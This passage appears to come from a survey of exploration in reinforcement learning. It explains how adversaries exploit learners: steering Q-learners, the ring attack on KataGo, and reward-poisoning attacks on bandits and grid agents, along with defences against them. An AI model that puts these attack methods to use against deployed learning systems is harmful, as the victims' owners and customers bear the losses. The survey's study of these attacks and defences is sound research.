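Death knows the current policy, so the traveller survives only 9.5% of the time, even if over many days it spends half of its time in each city, as it would if it flipped a coin. If ε falls to zero, the traveller's chance of survival also falls to zero.

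Boltzmann exploration can do better in this game, because the probability of choosing each action can approach 50% as the two Q-values get closer, instead of jumping between 95% and 5%. Bell and colleagues report that some value-based agents learn to choose uniformly in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

But Boltzmann exploration doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one-third. This policy earns about 2 per round. Near it, whichever action the agent slightly favours earns the most, so learning pushes the agent further away. Once any action's probability falls to a quarter or less, the agent earns less than 0.33. Bell and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann agent that reduces its randomness slowly enough almost surely never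 settles on a policy in this game.

In another of their examples, the environment punishes predictability but one action always looks better. If p is the probability of the first action, the rewards are

- first action: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²
- second action: −100(p − 1/2)²

The first action always earns 1 more than the second, so a greedy learner moves towards taking it every time and ends up earning −24. The best policy takes it 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5. A floor of ε = 0.1 raises the greedy learner's reward only to −19.3. The agent has correctly learned the difference between the two actions, but its Q-values don't show the effect of changing its whole policy.

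Bell and colleagues still expect practical methods to build on value-based learning. They think most real tasks respond only partly to the agent's policy. They suggest adding ways to detect and correct the failures, which would require the agent to recognise when its environment is responding to its policy.

### Recognising an environment that reacts

Ortega and Legg show that knowing how often an agent chooses each action isn't enough to judge how predictable it is. They compare two ways of playing 1,000 rounds on their two-armed machines. One flips a fair coin each round, and the other pulls each arm 500 times in a fixed order. The table gives the win rates calculated from their formula.

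| Machine | Coin flips | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly (β = 1) | 50% | 72% |
| Indifferent (β = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Adversarial (β = −1) | 50% | 28% |
| Very adversarial (β = −2) | 50% | 13% |

Both methods use each arm about equally often, but the machine can predict only the fixed order. The ε-greedy traveller who keeps switching cities is predictable in the same way.

The model behind these numbers treats the environment as a player with a usual strategy from which it can depart at a price. The agent and the environment share one objective:

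average reward − (1/α) × (the agent's departure from its usual strategy) − (1/β) × (the environment's departure from its usual strategy).

The departures are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent and a friendly environment both maximise this expression, while a hostile environment minimises it.

Ortega and Legg suggest testing whether the environment's moves depend on the agent's policy once the agent's action is known. An indifferent machine shows no such dependence. With the adversarial machine, an agent that flips a coin would find the prize on the second arm 60% of the time, but if it then pulled only that arm, the prize would be there 36% of the time. After 100 rounds of each, the 24-percentage-point difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error, so the agent would probably notice it.

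They also suggest estimating β from experience. The agent would keep a probability for each possible value of β and each possible usual strategy, draw one combination at random in each round, and play the best response to it. Their model covers only a single round, so either method needs further assumptions about how the environment behaves over time, for example that its attitude doesn't change.

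Knowing β would also help the agent decide which actions to randomise over. In one of Ortega and Legg's experiments, a machine had four arms, and the arms with higher average rewards had less variable ones. When β was close to zero, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest average. Against a hostile machine, it randomised among several arms. With a friendly machine, it pulled one arm every time, but at higher values of β that arm had a lower average and more variable rewards. A friend can improve such arms more easily. For normally distributed rewards, raising an arm's average by a given amount takes a quarter as much effort if its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1. An ε-greedy agent would ignore this difference when it picked a random arm.

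A small amount of randomness did help in another of their experiments. An agent had to separate 25 points into two groups with a straight line, while the environment chose the labels. Against an agent with a fixed strategy, a hostile environment flipped the labels and caused nearly as many errors as possible. When the agent could respond, it randomised its choice of line slightly, which prevented the environment from flipping all the labels and significantly improved the agent's results. The agent chose this randomness to suit the opponent, and the opponent was also penalised for changing the labels.

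An environment can also predict an agent without watching its past choices. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must be able to reflect on its own behaviour to do well across many such environments.

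Randomness protects an agent from a simulator only if the simulator can't reproduce the random draw. A computer program usually gets its random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed. An opponent with a copy of the program and the seed could calculate every coin flip in advance and win every round of the box game. The designer can publish the agent's probabilities but has to keep the seed secret or use a physical source of randomness.

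## Opponents that exploit the learning rule or gaps in skill

If an agent keeps its random choices secret, an opponent can't know its next move, but the opponent can exploit the agent without guessing that move. An agent that is still learning changes its action probabilities after every reward, so an opponent who influences those rewards can steer the changes. An opponent can also lead an agent into situations it never learned to handle.

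### A burglar who trains the guard

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies players who behave one way to shape an opponent's expectations and then switch. The paper distinguishes this from unpredictability, so a player who announces a mixed strategy and sticks to it isn't deceiving anyone. In a game adapted from the paper, a guard watches either a warehouse or a shop each night, while a burglar either raids the warehouse or sets off a false alarm at the shop.

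| | Guard at the warehouse | Guard at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Raid on the warehouse | burglar 1, guard 1 | burglar 5, guard 0 |
| False alarm at the shop | burglar 0, guard 0 | burglar 0, guard 1 |

A false alarm earns the burglar nothing, so a burglar who thinks only about tonight always raids. The guard then learns to watch the warehouse, and each earns 1 per night.

Suppose the guard is a Q-learner with one Q-value for each place, a learning rate of 0.5 and no random moves. The Q-values start at 0.8 for the warehouse and 0.3 for the shop. A burglar who knows this can do better:

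| Night | Guard watches | Burglar | Burglar earns | Warehouse Q-value afterwards | Shop Q-value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warehouse | False alarm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Warehouse | False alarm | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Shop | Raid | 5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Warehouse | False alarm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Shop | Raid | 5 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

After two nights the burglar has earned 2 less than by raiding every night. After five nights the burglar has 10 instead of 5, and the guard has earned nothing. If the pattern continues, the burglar averages 2.5 per night.

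An ε-greedy guard does little better. If the burglar sets off the alarm whenever the warehouse has the higher Q-value and raids whenever the shop does, the guard always earns 0 from the greedy choice and 1 from the other. The two places are then symmetrical for the guard, so each is the greedy choice half the time, and the burglar averages 2.5 − ε.

| ε | Burglar raids every night | Burglar trains the guard |
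|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At ε = 0.5, this kind of training no longer benefits the burglar, but only because the guard now leaves the warehouse open so often that the burglar can earn 2 just by raiding.

A more patient burglar can exploit the fact that Q-learning updates only the action taken. On night 3, the burglar could set off another false alarm while the guard is at the shop. The shop's Q-value would rise to 0.65, and the burglar could raid twice before the guard returned to the warehouse. Repeating this pushes the warehouse's Q-value lower each time, and each pair of false alarms allows one more raid than the last. Against a guard who never moves at random, the burglar's average approaches 5.

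Random moves hinder this plan. A guard who happens to visit the warehouse during a raid earns 1 there, which raises the warehouse's Q-value back to at least 0.5. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a related problem without any strategic opponent. When two ε-greedy Q-learners play each other and explore rarely, their estimates for neglected actions become outdated, and the learners can fall into unintended cycles of cooperation. Algorithms that update every action's estimate at the same speed avoid this. A guard who heard each morning where the burglar had been could update both Q-values, which would limit even the patient burglar to 2.5.

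The guard's best defence is to stop learning and always watch the warehouse. The burglar's best reply is then to raid every night, which earns each of them 1 per night, the most the guard can earn. This guard does well despite being perfectly predictable, so the earlier losses came from the learning rule rather than from predictability.

### Turning the Q-values into a control problem

*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) gives a general method for finding such plans. The opponent knows the payoffs and the learning algorithm, and sees each action after the learner takes it. It can therefore compute the learner's Q-values exactly by repeating the learner's calculations, even though the learner chooses its actions at random.

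The opponent then treats the Q-values as the state of an MDP. Its moves are the actions, its payoffs are the rewards, and the learner's update rule determines how the state changes. Because Q-values vary continuously, Arslantas and colleagues divide each Q-value's range into 100 intervals (20 when there are two learners). They solve the resulting finite problem by dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by accounting for the value of the states that may follow.

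The victims used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 0.01 (β = 100 in the earlier notation) and a learning rate of 0.05. At this temperature, a victim choosing between two actions picks the one with the higher Q-value 99.3% of the time if the difference is 0.05. The table compares what the opponent earned by planning with what it earned as another Q-learner.

| Game | Opponent uses Q-learning | Opponent plans |
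|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one learner | 0.104 | 0.205 |
| Zero-sum game with four actions each, one learner | 0.447 | 0.534 |
| Two learners with opposed interests to the opponent | −0.147 | −0.081 |
| Two learners with the same interests as the opponent | 0.159 | 0.240 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two Q-learners cooperated about 95% of the time. With a planning opponent, cooperation fell to 60%, because the opponent steered the learner into cooperating while the opponent defected.

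Steering can also help the learner. In the last row, the two learners' payoffs rose to 0.240 as well. *LOQA* (2024) uses the same influence to encourage cooperation. Its agent defects more often after the other player defects, which lowers that player's Q-value for defecting.

Arslantas and colleagues tested only one level of exploration, so their results don't show how much a more random learner would lose. Their theory gives little reason to expect randomness to defeat the method. Dividing Q-values into intervals introduces an error whose upper bound is inversely proportional to the temperature, so the planning problem is easier to approximate when the learner is more random. But such a learner may be harder to steer, because its choices depend less on its Q-values.

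The size of the game may protect the learner more. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, even in zero-sum games, it is NP-hard to plan optimally against a learner that always plays whatever would have earned the most against the opponent's past moves. No known algorithm can efficiently find even a roughly optimal plan for every such game. An opponent may still find a plan that is profitable but not optimal.

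### What an opponent can take from a no-regret learner

Exp3 and similar methods guarantee low regret, which limits the learner's loss but not the opponent's gain. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares the opponent's gain with the *Stackelberg value*, which is the most the opponent could earn by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner choose the best reply. In the burglar game, this value is 2.5. The burglar announces that slightly more than half of the nights will be false alarms, so the guard's best reply is to go to the shop, and the raids on the other nights earn 5 each.

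Under a mild assumption about the game, the opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues prove that it can't get more in the long run if the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, or if the learner has only two actions. An Exp3 guard would therefore hold the patient burglar to 2.5, about half of what the burglar could take from the Q-learner that makes no random moves. The opponent is guaranteed to get close to the Stackelberg value only against a single learner, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which it earns less.

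With three actions, the learner can lose more. In the next game, the opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is close to 0. Bottom is profitable only if the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom most of the time prefers Middle.

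Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always picks the column with the highest total so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. At the end of those rounds, Left has a total of 100, Right has 0 and Middle has −5,000. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left's total falls below zero after 100 rounds, but Middle's takes all 5,000 remaining rounds to return to zero, so the learner plays Right for the last 4,900. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages 0.98 per round over the whole game.

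The learner ends with a total of 0, and no fixed column would have earned more, so it has no regret. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every *mean-based* learner, one that rarely plays an action whose past total is far below that of the best action. Common versions of Exp3 are mean-based. The game must be long enough for the learner's play to settle in each half.

A small ε changes little. If the learner picked a column at random 10% of the time, the opponent would still earn about 0.8 per round.

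The learner can solve the problem by keeping a stronger kind of regret low. *Swap regret* measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. In this example, it would have earned 4,900 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. Existing algorithms bring average swap regret to zero by changing what the agent learns from its past moves.

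### Pricing algorithms

Online sellers use algorithms that react to competitors' prices, which gives rivals a commercial reason to exploit them. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) used simulated markets to attack three Q-learning algorithms from earlier research, which they call TES, KLN and CAL. Each algorithm had trained against a copy of itself and then stopped learning and exploring, so it always responded the same way to the same pair of prices.

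The attacker first varied its own price to map these responses, which took at most 1,753 steps. It then calculated which repeating sequence of prices would earn it the highest average profit. Against TES, for example, it kept its price just below the victim's and took every customer. Each cell in the table gives the victim's profit, followed by its rival's.

| Victim | Rival uses the same algorithm | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker maximises joint profit |
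|---|---|---|---|
| TES | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| KLN | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| CAL | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

Rocher and colleagues included the last column because a firm that suddenly loses its profits will probably change its algorithm. When they let the victim retrain after each attack and then let the attacker start again, both firms' profits tended to fall. Against TES, both were earning nothing after a few rounds. An attacker may therefore prefer to keep the victim's profits high, at the customers' expense.

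Here the victims' predictability did help the attacker, since it could learn each response from one observation. Rocher and colleagues didn't test a victim that kept exploring. With ε = 0.1, the attacker would see the usual response at least 90% of the time, so the most common response in three observations would be the usual one about 97% of the time. An exploration floor would roughly triple the observations needed to learn the victim's responses and sometimes disrupt the attacker's price sequence, but the victim would still respond badly to the same prices.

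### Robots that fall over and Go programs that miss a trap

An opponent can also attack a frozen policy by training against it until it finds a weakness. Gleave and colleagues did this in 2020 with simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Their adversary learned to lie on the ground rather than block, moving its limbs in ways that made the runner fall without being touched. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, it did much better. Hiding the position didn't make the runner harder to predict, so the problem was how it reacted to seeing something unfamiliar.

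*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won every game against KataGo without search, and 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of games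 when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, but it lost to human amateurs.

KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and also tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

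| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

These defences worked well against the adversaries KataGo had already faced. After the nine rounds, it beat all the earlier adversaries, but a separately trained one still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended version. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only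 opponents with the same blind spots.

### Why unpredictability wouldn't save KataGo

KataGo's search is partly random, and the program picks its final move at random, favouring the moves it has examined most. Even an exact simulation can therefore predict a different move from the one KataGo makes. The adversary usually used a much cruder model, in which KataGo didn't search at all. A more accurate model helped an earlier version of the adversary, but made no difference to the final version in tests where KataGo searched up to 128 positions per move.

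Results from human play are stronger evidence. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The player couldn't calculate KataGo's next move but could steer the game towards a position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a losing game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

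Random moves wouldn't correct that judgement. With ε = 0.05, KataGo would make about five random moves in every hundred. One of them might save the ring by luck, but most would weaken its position. More search helps because it sometimes reveals the danger in time, and training on ring positions helps because KataGo learns to recognise some of them.

Acting randomly can hide an agent's next move, but an opponent who sees the moves afterwards may still infer the learning rule, and randomness doesn't give the agent skills it lacks. A designer worried about manipulation should therefore consider freezing the policy or using a learner with low swap regret. But a frozen policy gives an adversary a fixed target to train against, so before freezing it, the designer should train new adversaries against it to look for missing skills.

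## Does continued exploration protect against corrupted rewards?

An attacker who alters rewards sees each of the agent's moves before choosing the false reward, so random moves don't surprise the attacker. Exploration could still help because the agent keeps trying actions that the attacker wants it to avoid. The attacker then has to keep falsifying rewards, and once the attack ends, the agent can learn what those actions are really worth.

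### What the attacker pays

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack on ε-greedy bandit agents. The attacker wants the agent to pull a target arm, which isn't the best one, as often as possible. The attacker doesn't change the target's rewards. Whenever the agent pulls another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average slightly below the target's.

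Suppose an app chooses between two restaurants, and the attacker's restaurant has a true average rating of 3 while its rival's is 4. The rival's recorded average is 2.9 after ten visits, and the next diner gives it a 4. The attacker changes this rating to 2.9, lowering it by 1.1 points. The attacker doesn't need to know the true averages, because it estimates them from the ratings it sees and keeps a safety margin that shrinks as ratings accumulate.

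Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every greedy choice then goes to the target, whatever the exploration schedule. So the attacker pays only when the agent explores, and the leading term of its total cost is

(the sum of the gaps) × (the sum of ε over all rounds) / K.

An arm's gap is how far its true average reward exceeds the target arm's. The table gives the result for two arms over a million rounds with a gap of 1, where t is the round number.

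| | ε = min(1, 2/t) | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost | 14 | 50,000 |
| Agent's loss under attack | 999,986 | 950,000 |
| Agent's loss from random pulls without an attack | 14 | 50,000 |

With a constant ε, the attacker must alter the rewards by about 3,600 times as much in total, but it controls the agent's greedy choices either way. It alters rewards by 5 points for every 95 points the agent loses. Even when nobody attacks, the agent loses as many points to its own exploration as an attacker would have to alter.

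*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that for any agent whose regret is R without an attack, an attacker with a budget proportional to R can make the agent's regret grow linearly with the number of rounds. Making the agent explore more can therefore increase the budget an attacker needs, but it also increases the agent's regret when there is no attack to a similar degree.

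The attack also worked in simulations by Jun and colleagues. With a gap of 0.1 and ε = 1/t, the agent pulled the worse arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without the attack.

### Other ways of exploring

A UCB agent explores without random moves, but this makes it no safer. Jun and colleagues made a UCB agent pull the target arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 pulls of that arm without an attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the beginning, when a few large reductions made the better arm look so bad that its exploration bonus took a very long time to make up the difference.

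*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) presents an attack in which the total change to the rewards grows only as √(ln T), where T is the number of rounds, and proves that no attack can do much better. Going from a million rounds to a trillion raises √(ln T) by only 41%.

Exp3 is also vulnerable to corrupted rewards, although it does well against an opponent who predicts its moves. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any no-regret bandit algorithm choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while changing the rewards by an average amount per round that goes to zero. Exp3's guarantee applies to the rewards it receives, so if the attacker has lowered the rewards of every other arm, the target is the best arm by that measure.

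Random moves help if the attacker has to set the false rewards before the agent chooses its action. The attacker must then lower the better arm's reward in every round, since it can't tell when the agent will explore. In the two-arm example, that would take about a million points of corruption instead of 14. Wang and colleagues point out that several earlier defences rely on random pulls and therefore fail against an attacker who waits to see the action.

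### After the attack stops

Suppose the attack ends at round t₀. The agent still favours the target arm, and greedy choices won't correct this, because the target arm's rewards were never corrupted. The agent has to try the other arm to discover that its rewards have improved.

If ε = cK/t, the agent randomly pulls a given arm with probability c/t in round t. Between rounds t₀ and t, it makes about c × ln(t/t₀) such pulls. Setting this equal to n gives

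t = t₀ × e^(n/c).

With a constant ε, n pulls take about nK/ε rounds. For two arms and c = 1, the next table shows how long the agent waits after an attack that ends at round 1,000,000.

| Honest samples needed | Extra rounds, ε = 2/t | Extra rounds, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 million | 20 |
| 5 | 147 million | 100 |
| 10 | 22 billion | 200 |

A larger c shortens the wait. With c = 6, ten samples take 4.3 million extra rounds.

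If the attacker has pushed an arm's average over N recorded rewards to m below the target's, the arm needs about N × m / gap honest samples to overtake the target. With a gap of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the safety margin that Jun and colleagues used, the agent with a fading ε has about 14 false records and needs one honest sample. The agent with a constant ε has about 50,000 and needs about 85, but it still recovers much sooner, after about 1,700 rounds instead of 1.7 million.

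An attacker can also prolong the damage by lowering the arm's rewards further. For each extra point, an agent needs one more uncorrupted sample. This delays the agent with the constant ε by 20 rounds, but multiplies the waiting time of the agent whose exploration fades by 2.7.

The best argument for using an exploration floor against reward poisoning is that it helps the agent recover quickly. Quick recovery matters most when nobody notices the attack, because an engineer who did notice could delete the suspect records and raise ε again.

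The agent wouldn't need exploration to recover if the attacker had raised the target's rewards instead of lowering the others. Once the false bonuses stopped, the target's observed average would fall. But Jun and colleagues reject this attack as inefficient, because the attacker would have to add a bonus every time the agent pulled the target.

### Flipped rewards in a grid

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, tested how exploration affects an agent that has to learn a route. They trained Sarsa agents on fifty random 20×20 grids with obstacles. The goal squares were 20 to 25 steps from the start and gave rewards of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, while all other squares gave no reward. One move in ten went in the wrong direction, and an episode ended after 500 steps if the agent hadn't reached a goal.

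From episode 1,000, when the agents had learned a route, an attacker flipped the sign of the goal reward with probability p. At p = 0.3, every agent's results fell sharply within a few episodes. The attack destroyed the policy of the agent that never explored. Agents with a low ε later recovered part of their performance and did better than agents with a high ε. When p was above 0.4, all the policies failed, although agents with an ε above 0.7 sometimes reached a goal by chance.

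In principle, an agent could withstand more than this. The average recorded reward at a goal is (1 − 2p) times the true reward, so at p = 0.3 a goal worth 1 averages 0.4. The average rewards at all the goals shrink by the same factor, so the best route stays the same for any p below 0.5. A Sarsa agent that met the conditions of Singh and colleagues' theorem, including learning rates that fall to zero, would still find that route.

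Majadas and colleagues used a constant learning rate of 0.125, so a few recent rewards could change an estimate a lot. At p = 0.3, an estimate of 0.4 turns negative after three flipped rewards in a row, and a run like that takes about 50 visits on average. At p = 0.4, the estimate averages only 0.2, so two flips in a row are enough, and they take about nine visits.

Once the agent's estimate for the goal is negative, it ranks squares that give no reward above the goal. A greedy agent then avoids the goal, so it rarely receives the uncorrupted rewards that would correct the estimate. An agent that occasionally moves at random still returns to the goal, and at p = 0.3 most of the rewards it receives there are uncorrupted.

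But too many random moves lengthen the trip to the goal, so an agent with a high ε reaches it less often. The agent also has less to learn from when it does, because the reward is discounted at each step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth 0.28 from 25 steps away and 0.006 from 100 steps away. That is why a low ε did better than either no exploration or a lot of it. The scores also included the agents' random moves, so a high ε lowered the scores directly. Even without an attack, agents with an ε above 0.7 moved almost at random.

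ε-greedy exploration did better than Boltzmann exploration, which Majadas and colleagues call softmax. The Boltzmann agents learned more slowly and didn't recover after the attack began. A likely reason is that false rewards shrink the differences between Q-values, which makes a Boltzmann agent more random. If two actions differ by 0.1 and the temperature is 0.1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. If the attack shrinks the difference to 0.04, this falls to 60%. An ε-greedy agent's probabilities stay the same as long as the better action still ranks first.

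### A schedule that fades during the attack

In a second experiment, Majadas and colleagues lowered ε linearly from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes and began the attack at the start of training. When p was below 0.3, the agents learned routes only a few steps longer than the best one. At p = 0.3 or 0.4, the policies got worse once ε became small, and at p = 0.5 or above, the agents never learned a route.

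Majadas and colleagues conclude that the fading schedule is more robust than a constant ε. Their evidence is limited because they report constant-ε results mainly for p = 0.3 and above, while the fading schedule did best below 0.3. The schedule also reached zero only in the last episode. An agent that had been greedy for thousands of episodes would have had more time to encounter an unlucky run of flips and no random moves to help it recover.

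The attack needed the fewest flips when it flipped every reward. At p = 0.3, the attacker needed more than 1,000 flips to destroy the policies that explored most. At p = 0.7, fewer than 400 flips were enough to destroy every policy that still followed a learned route, and flipping every reward took about half as many. Consecutive flips do more harm because no uncorrupted rewards come between them. Six flips in a row turn an estimate of 1 negative.

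### An attacker who watches the Q-values

Unlike random flips, the attacks in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) depend on what the agent has learned so far. The attacker sees the Q-values of an ε-greedy Q-learner and adjusts each false reward accordingly. In the paper's main example, the agent moves along a corridor of five squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the agent should always go right. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost square.

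A non-adaptive attacker fixes a false reward for each action in each state and waits for the agent to learn from these rewards. But the agent has to visit the leftmost square first, and because it prefers to go right, it gets there only if it makes enough random moves to the left. The table gives the average number of steps this takes for an agent that starts next to the goal and returns to that square each time it reaches the goal.

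| ε | Average steps to reach the leftmost square |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 million |
| 0.1 | 8,040 |
| 0.5 | 72 |

More exploration therefore helps this attacker. At ε = 0.1, each extra square in the corridor multiplies the waiting time by about 19.

An adaptive attacker can use false rewards to lure the agent to a target state rather than wait for it to get there by chance. It begins with the target state furthest from the start. There, it lowers the reward whenever the agent takes an action the attacker doesn't want, until the wanted action has the highest Q-value. It then does the same in the next target state, working back towards the start.

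With ε = 0.1, the non-adaptive attack took about 9,430 steps to impose its policy and the adaptive one took about 30. A version of the adaptive attack refined by deep reinforcement learning took 13. The comparison favors the adaptive attacks because they could change each reward by up to 1, while the non-adaptive attack could change it by only 0.2. When Zhang and colleagues limited both kinds to 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no faster.

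Their upper limit on the adaptive attack's duration includes two factors that depend on ε:

- 1/(1 − ε), because the attacker can steer only the greedy moves.
- (the number of actions ÷ ε) raised to the number of target states, because the agent may need random moves to get past states where the attacker has already changed its behaviour.

As ε rises, the first factor slows the attack and the second speeds it up. At ε = 0.1, the first factor adds only 11% to the attack time, so a little exploration barely slows an attacker who can lead the agent where they want. The second factor overstates the delay, because the attack takes the target states in an order meant to avoid such obstacles.

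An attacker can also use the agent's exploration to learn about the environment. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm and faces a series of learners. The attacker gives the first learners rewards of 0 or 1 by coin flip, regardless of their actions. Efficient learners respond by trying every action in every state. The attacker records what happens, then uses these records to poison later learners' rewards.

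### Environments that resist poisoning

Some attacks fail without extra exploration because the environment's rewards put the best action far enough ahead of the others. If an attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, Zhang and colleagues prove that the Q-values end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of their true values, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1, so the agent will learn the right policy if the best action's true Q-value in each state exceeds the others by more than 0.2. This result requires the agent to try every action infinitely often. Exploration that fades on a suitable schedule meets that condition, as does an exploration floor.

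Limiting the range of rewards can also stop an attack. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if every recorded reward must lie between 0 and 1, there are some policies an attacker cannot impose by changing rewards alone. The attacker in the paper leaves rewards unchanged for the actions it wants the agent to take, because changing them would mean tampering in almost every step.

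Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step by staying in one room and 0.9 by staying in another, and an attacker wants the robot to stay wherever it is. The attacker can record a reward of 0 for moving to the better room but can't change the 0.9 the robot earns by staying there. Moving therefore still earns more total reward than staying in the worse room if at least two steps remain.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. The test is whether false rewards exist that make the attacker's policy the best one by a positive margin, without changing the rewards received by following it. If they do, the average amount by which the attacker changes the rewards per step can go to zero. If not, the total change has to grow in proportion to the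 length of training, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

For example, suppose a shop tests a low, a middle and a high price, and its learner fits a straight line to profit as a function of price. No straight line is highest in the middle, so the attacker can't make the middle price look best. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to linear approximations of more complex tasks. The test distinguished tasks that were easy to poison from those that were hard, though its results aren't guaranteed to hold for the original tasks.

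### Learners designed for false rewards

A learner can also allow for false rewards in its own calculations. Wang and colleagues analyse a method that starts with an upper limit C on the total falsification. It pulls the arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward falls too far below the best average. Ordinary methods of this kind allow for chance errors in the averages. This one also adds C/N to the error allowed for each arm, where N is the number of times that arm has been pulled, because an attacker limited to C can't shift an average of N rewards by more than C/N.

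Suppose two arms differ by 0.5 in mean reward and the learner plays a million rounds. The table gives its approximate regret, ignoring chance variation in the rewards.

| Situation | Pulls of each arm before the worse one goes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes C = 0, no attack | 450 | 230 |
| Learner assumes C = 100, no attack | 1,100 | 550 |
| Learner assumes C = 100, attacker spends 100 | 1,400 | 700 |

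An attacker could keep an ε-greedy agent with ε = min(1, 2/t) on the worse arm for all million rounds by altering rewards by about 7 points in total, and the agent would lose about 500,000 points. Against an agent with a constant ε = 0.1, a budget of 100 points would run out after about 4,000 rounds. That agent would lose about 27,000 points in total, almost all of it through its own random moves after the attack. So a constant ε is much better than a decaying one against this attacker, but the specialised learner is better still because it makes no random moves and stops exploring once it has ruled out the worse arm.

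Its weakness is that it assumes an attack budget of at most C. If the attacker exceeds that limit, the learner may drop the best arm and never try it again. Wang and colleagues also give a method that doesn't need to know C, with regret of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. An attack budget of order √T can be enough to make this method's regret linear. For a million rounds, that is a budget in the thousands or less.

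In *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker can change the reward by any amount, but only in a fixed share of rounds, chosen at random. They use each arm's median reward instead of its average. Ratings of 4, 4 and −1,000 have an average of −331 but a median of 4.

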